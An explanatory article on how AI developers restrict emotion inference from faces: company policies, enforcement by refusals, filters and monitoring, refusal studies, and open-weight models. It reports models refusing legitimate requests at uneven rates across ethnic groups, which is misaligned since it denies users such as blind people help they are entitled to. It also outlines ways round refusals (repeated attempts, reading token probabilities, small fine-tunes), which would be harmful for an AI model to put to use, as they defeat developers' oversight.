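On June 21, 2022, Microsoft stopped offering emotion recognition to new customers of Azure Face, a cloud service that analyzes pictures of faces. Existing customers could use the feature until June 30, 2023. The company also removed estimates of gender and age and the detection of smiles, hair, facial hair and makeup. Fortune (2022) reported that the announcement came with 27 pages of internal rules for Microsoft's AI products.

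Microsoft gave three reasons for removing emotion recognition. The technology raised privacy concerns, experts don't agree on what "emotions" are, and the link between expressions and emotional states doesn't generalize across uses, regions and groups of people. The company also warned that customers could use emotion estimates to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services.

Azure Face can still detect a face and report whether it is blurred, turned away or wearing glasses. Microsoft also kept the retired features available for some accessibility uses, such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. The scientific doubts apply to that app too, but a user who hears that a friend looks sad can check by asking the friend, whereas a rejected job applicant may never learn that a program labeled them angry.

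Some researchers thought the change was too limited. *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* points out that the change applied only to Azure Face. For other systems that infer emotions, Microsoft had promised only careful analysis.

### No emotion feature to switch off

Microsoft was able to remove emotion recognition from Azure Face because it was a separate feature. A general VLM has no such separate feature, because the same network processes both "What is this man holding?" and "How does this man feel?" and outputs ordinary text for each.

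A developer could try to erase what a model has learned about emotions, but this would probably damage other abilities. CLIP's emotion neurons, for example, also respond to drawings and written words, so a model without such features might be worse at describing a comic strip. Developers mostly leave the ability in place and restrict how people use it.

### What the four companies' policies ban

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban inferring a person's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety needs. The ban closely follows the European Union's, and an OpenAI help page lists the same use among those EU law prohibits. But OpenAI's policy applies to customers everywhere and isn't limited to faces or other biometric data.

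Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans building or supporting systems that infer people's emotions in any setting, except for medical or safety reasons. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, the current version took effect on November 12, 2026.

Microsoft's code of conduct for business customers bans inferring emotional states from facial expressions, facial movements or speech patterns, with no medical or safety exception. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) doesn't mention emotions.

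| Company | Date of policy | Where emotion inference is banned | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 20, 2026 | Work and education | Medical or safety needs, and uses OpenAI approves |
| Anthropic | November 12, 2026 | Everywhere | Medical or safety reasons, and analysis that people have agreed to |
| Microsoft | April 1, 2025 | Everywhere | Testing and improving safety systems |
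| Google | December 17, 2024 | No specific ban | Not applicable |

Google's policy still limits some of these uses. It bans illegal activity, so a recruiter in France who used Gemini to infer an applicant's emotions would violate it. It also bans monitoring people without their consent, using biometrics without legally required consent, and making harmful automated decisions about employment without human supervision. A recruiter in a place with no relevant law could probably ask Gemini how a consenting applicant feels, as long as a person made the hiring decision.

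The other policies have unclear limits too. OpenAI doesn't define "workplace", so a recruiter might argue that an applicant at home isn't in one, although the European Commission includes applicants in the EU's ban. Anthropic's policy allows analysis that "individuals have agreed to". Its examples are fraud checks and consumer apps, but an employer might claim that an applicant who ticked a consent box has agreed. Anthropic separately requires employers to have a qualified person review any AI recommendation about hiring and to tell the applicant that they used AI.

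The rules can also depend on which company sells access to a model. Suppose a hotel wants to infer guests' moods from lobby cameras. OpenAI's ban on emotion inference doesn't cover hotel guests, although its separate ban on classifying people by their biometric data might. If the hotel uses the same model through Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft's code of conduct clearly prohibits the plan.

OpenAI requires its approval for any law enforcement use. Anthropic bans using its models to suggest whom the police should investigate or arrest, but it may agree to different restrictions in contracts with governments.

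### How companies enforce their rules

Contract terms work best on businesses that read them and would lose a lot if a developer closed their account. Anthropic may warn customers or limit or end their use, and OpenAI and Microsoft can also withdraw access. But contract terms don't help developers detect violations, and they may deter careful customers from useful work. Microsoft's code of conduct has no accessibility exception, so a charity that built an app for blind people on Microsoft's models apparently couldn't offer the emotion labels that Microsoft kept for Seeing AI.

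Developers can also train a model to refuse. This can stop a recruiter who openly asks which applicant seems most anxious. But the model often can't distinguish a job interview from a family video call. In those cases, developers have to choose between helping the recruiter and refusing a blind person who wants to know how a relative is reacting.

A filter is a separate program that checks a request, a picture or the model's answer, and blocks it if it seems to break the rules. It could catch a prompt such as "rate this employee's anger from 1 to 10" but might miss "describe the mood in this meeting". A strict filter could block a novelist's question about how to describe an angry face. Anthropic acknowledges that a user whose request is blocked hasn't necessarily violated its policy.

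In *Anatomy of a Feeling* (2025), researchers asked vision-language models to identify emotions from people's bodies, and a model refused to answer about some pictures labeled "disgust". The researchers suspected overly strict content filtering but couldn't see what had caused the refusals.

Account monitoring can reveal patterns that a single request doesn't. An account that sends thousands of webcam frames a day with the same question about mood is probably running an emotion-recognition product. A recruiter who uploads three frames once a month would be much harder to find. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, according to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

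Monitoring creates its own privacy problem, because reviewers may see pictures of people who never agreed to share them with an AI company. It could also flag an app for blind people, which might send many pictures of faces with questions about expressions, so the developer would have to ask what the app is for.

### Do models refuse to answer?

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, a 2024 safety report, lists "ungrounded inferences" among the problems that outside testers looked for. These are conclusions that the input doesn't support, which could include a claim about what a stranger feels. The fact that testers looked for these inferences doesn't show how often the model refuses to make them.

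There is little recent evidence on how often models refuse to say how a pictured person feels. In the closest tests, which used other sensitive questions about people, models differed widely.

Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, showed six VLMs pictures of people from five ethnic groups and asked questions such as what positive qualities the models saw in the person. For each group, they used ten pictures and ten questions, and had every model answer each combination ten times. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini, refused at most 2.2% of the time. The other two refused much more often, and at different rates for different groups:

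| Model | Group with the most refusals | Group with the fewest refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | Asian, 50.8% | Black, 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | Asian, 64.7% | Middle Eastern, 49.1% |

The gaps remained when the researchers replaced their generated pictures with real photographs. If the same pattern held for questions about expressions, a blind user would get fewer answers about Asian friends than about Black friends. Testing only the accuracy of answers would miss this, because a refusal contains no label to check.

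A refusal may not be final either. In an experiment reported in *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), researchers asked GPT and Gemini models to alter pictures of people in ways that involved sensitive traits, sending each request five times. GPT refused more often than Gemini, but it sometimes complied with a request it had refused on another attempt. If a model refused 60% of the time and each attempt were independent, the chance of five refusals in a row would be 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so a recruiter who asked up to five times would have about a 92% chance of getting an answer.

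In tests of expression labeling, general models have mostly answered rather than refused. But GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered "neutral" so often that some of these answers may have been refusals. Zhang and colleagues scored GPT-4o at 1.4 out of 100 and GPT-5 at 16.3 on happiness, usually the easiest emotion to label, compared with 81.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same pictures.

The prompt gave the models a list of labels, and "neutral" may have been the closest they could get to declining. Nobody has confirmed this, but if it is true, answering "neutral" could be worse than refusing. A blind user who hears "I can't tell" can ask someone else, while one who hears "neutral" may believe that a smiling friend isn't smiling.

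The reason for a refusal matters too. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) describes a test with questions that a picture can't answer. It counts refusals that point to the missing evidence separately from other refusals. It also marks responses that refuse but still attempt an answer, such as "I can't know what she feels, but she is probably upset." For a question about felt emotion, "A photograph can't show that" is more useful than "I can't help with that", because the user learns why there is no answer.

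### "Appears to be smiling" and "is happy"

A model doesn't have to choose between refusing and claiming to know what someone feels. Its developer can train it to describe the face and leave the feeling open. These four answers to the same photograph make increasingly strong claims:

| Answer | What it describes | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| "The corners of her mouth are raised." | A facial movement | Look at the photograph |
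| "She appears to be smiling." | A facial expression | Look at the photograph |
| "Most people would say she looks happy." | Perceived emotion | Ask several observers |
| "She is happy." | Felt emotion | Ask her, though she may not say |

"Appears" helps only before a word that describes the visible expression. "She appears to be smiling" allows for a blurry picture or a partly hidden mouth. "She appears happy" can mean either that she looks happy to observers or that she probably is happy, and a hurried recruiter may well take it the second way.

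Microsoft's code makes a similar distinction. It bans inferring happiness or anger from a face, but doesn't treat the position of the mouth, "smile or frown", as a sensitive attribute. An earlier version, the *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, made the same exception for "mouth state". Customers can therefore apparently ask a general model whether someone is smiling, even though Microsoft removed smile detection from Azure Face in 2022.

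A prompt can ask for this kind of answer. *EmoteGPT* (2026), a paper on a system that creates 3D faces from written descriptions, used GPT-4o to describe the expressions in photographs. One sample answer mentions a slightly furrowed brow and parted lips, "which may suggest concentration or concern". For the applicant straining to hear a question, that would be much better than "angry", because it gives two possible explanations and shows the reader which movements they are based on.

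Blind people differ in what they want from these descriptions. In the diary study *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), some blind and low-vision people wanted to know about a pictured person's expression and emotions as well as their clothing and actions. A total ban on emotion words would deny them an impression that sighted people get at a glance.

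*Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) reports on users of Be My AI, an app that describes pictures to blind people and often ends with an interpretation. One participant wanted "only" the facts. Another liked hearing whether her dog seemed happy, but wanted to be able to change the description. These comments were about animals, but an app could offer the same choice for people. It could first describe a person's movements and situation and then, if the user asks, add how observers might interpret them.

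A model that describes only visible features, such as lowered brows, mainly helps people who want an accurate answer. It wouldn't stop a determined employer, because a recruiter can still misinterpret the description or feed it into another program that labels it "angry".

### Open-weight models run locally

Most of these controls depend on the developer's servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without an account, so the developer can't filter requests, see the pictures or cut off access.

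An open-weight model keeps its refusal training when someone downloads it, because that training is part of the model's parameters. Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-Vision, both open-weight, refused the most in Liao and colleagues' test. But the user controls everything around the model. Hallmen and colleagues ran their eleven models locally, which let them read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of a written answer. The same method could get a rating from a model that would refuse in writing, although its training might have made the probabilities less accurate.

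Users can also retrain the model. To test their method for detecting bias, Liao and colleagues trained three open-weight VLMs to answer negatively about companies such as Boeing and Starbucks. For each company, they used 100 critical examples and 100 examples on unrelated topics. One model's share of negative answers about the chosen companies rose from 7% to 85% on average, while its answers about the other companies hardly changed. The experiment didn't involve refusals, but it shows how few examples it can take to change one specific behavior.

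A developer can still attach a license to a model. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* covers a group of Google's health models and any models derived from them. It prohibits monitoring people without their consent and getting around safety filters. But if a clinic ran such a model on its own computer to watch its staff, Google would probably find out only if someone reported it.

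Whoever runs the model therefore has to make the decisions a developer would otherwise make, such as which questions to allow, how to word the answers and who may see them. This can be an advantage for a blind person who runs a model on a phone, because pictures of friends stay on the phone and no company's filter can block a question about a smile.

An employer who runs a model locally gets the same privacy from outsiders. The EU's ban still applies, and so does California's law once it takes effect, because both cover the employer's use of AI wherever the model runs. But no chatbot company would have records of the requests, so investigators would need access to the employer's own computers, or an employee willing to tell them what the software does.
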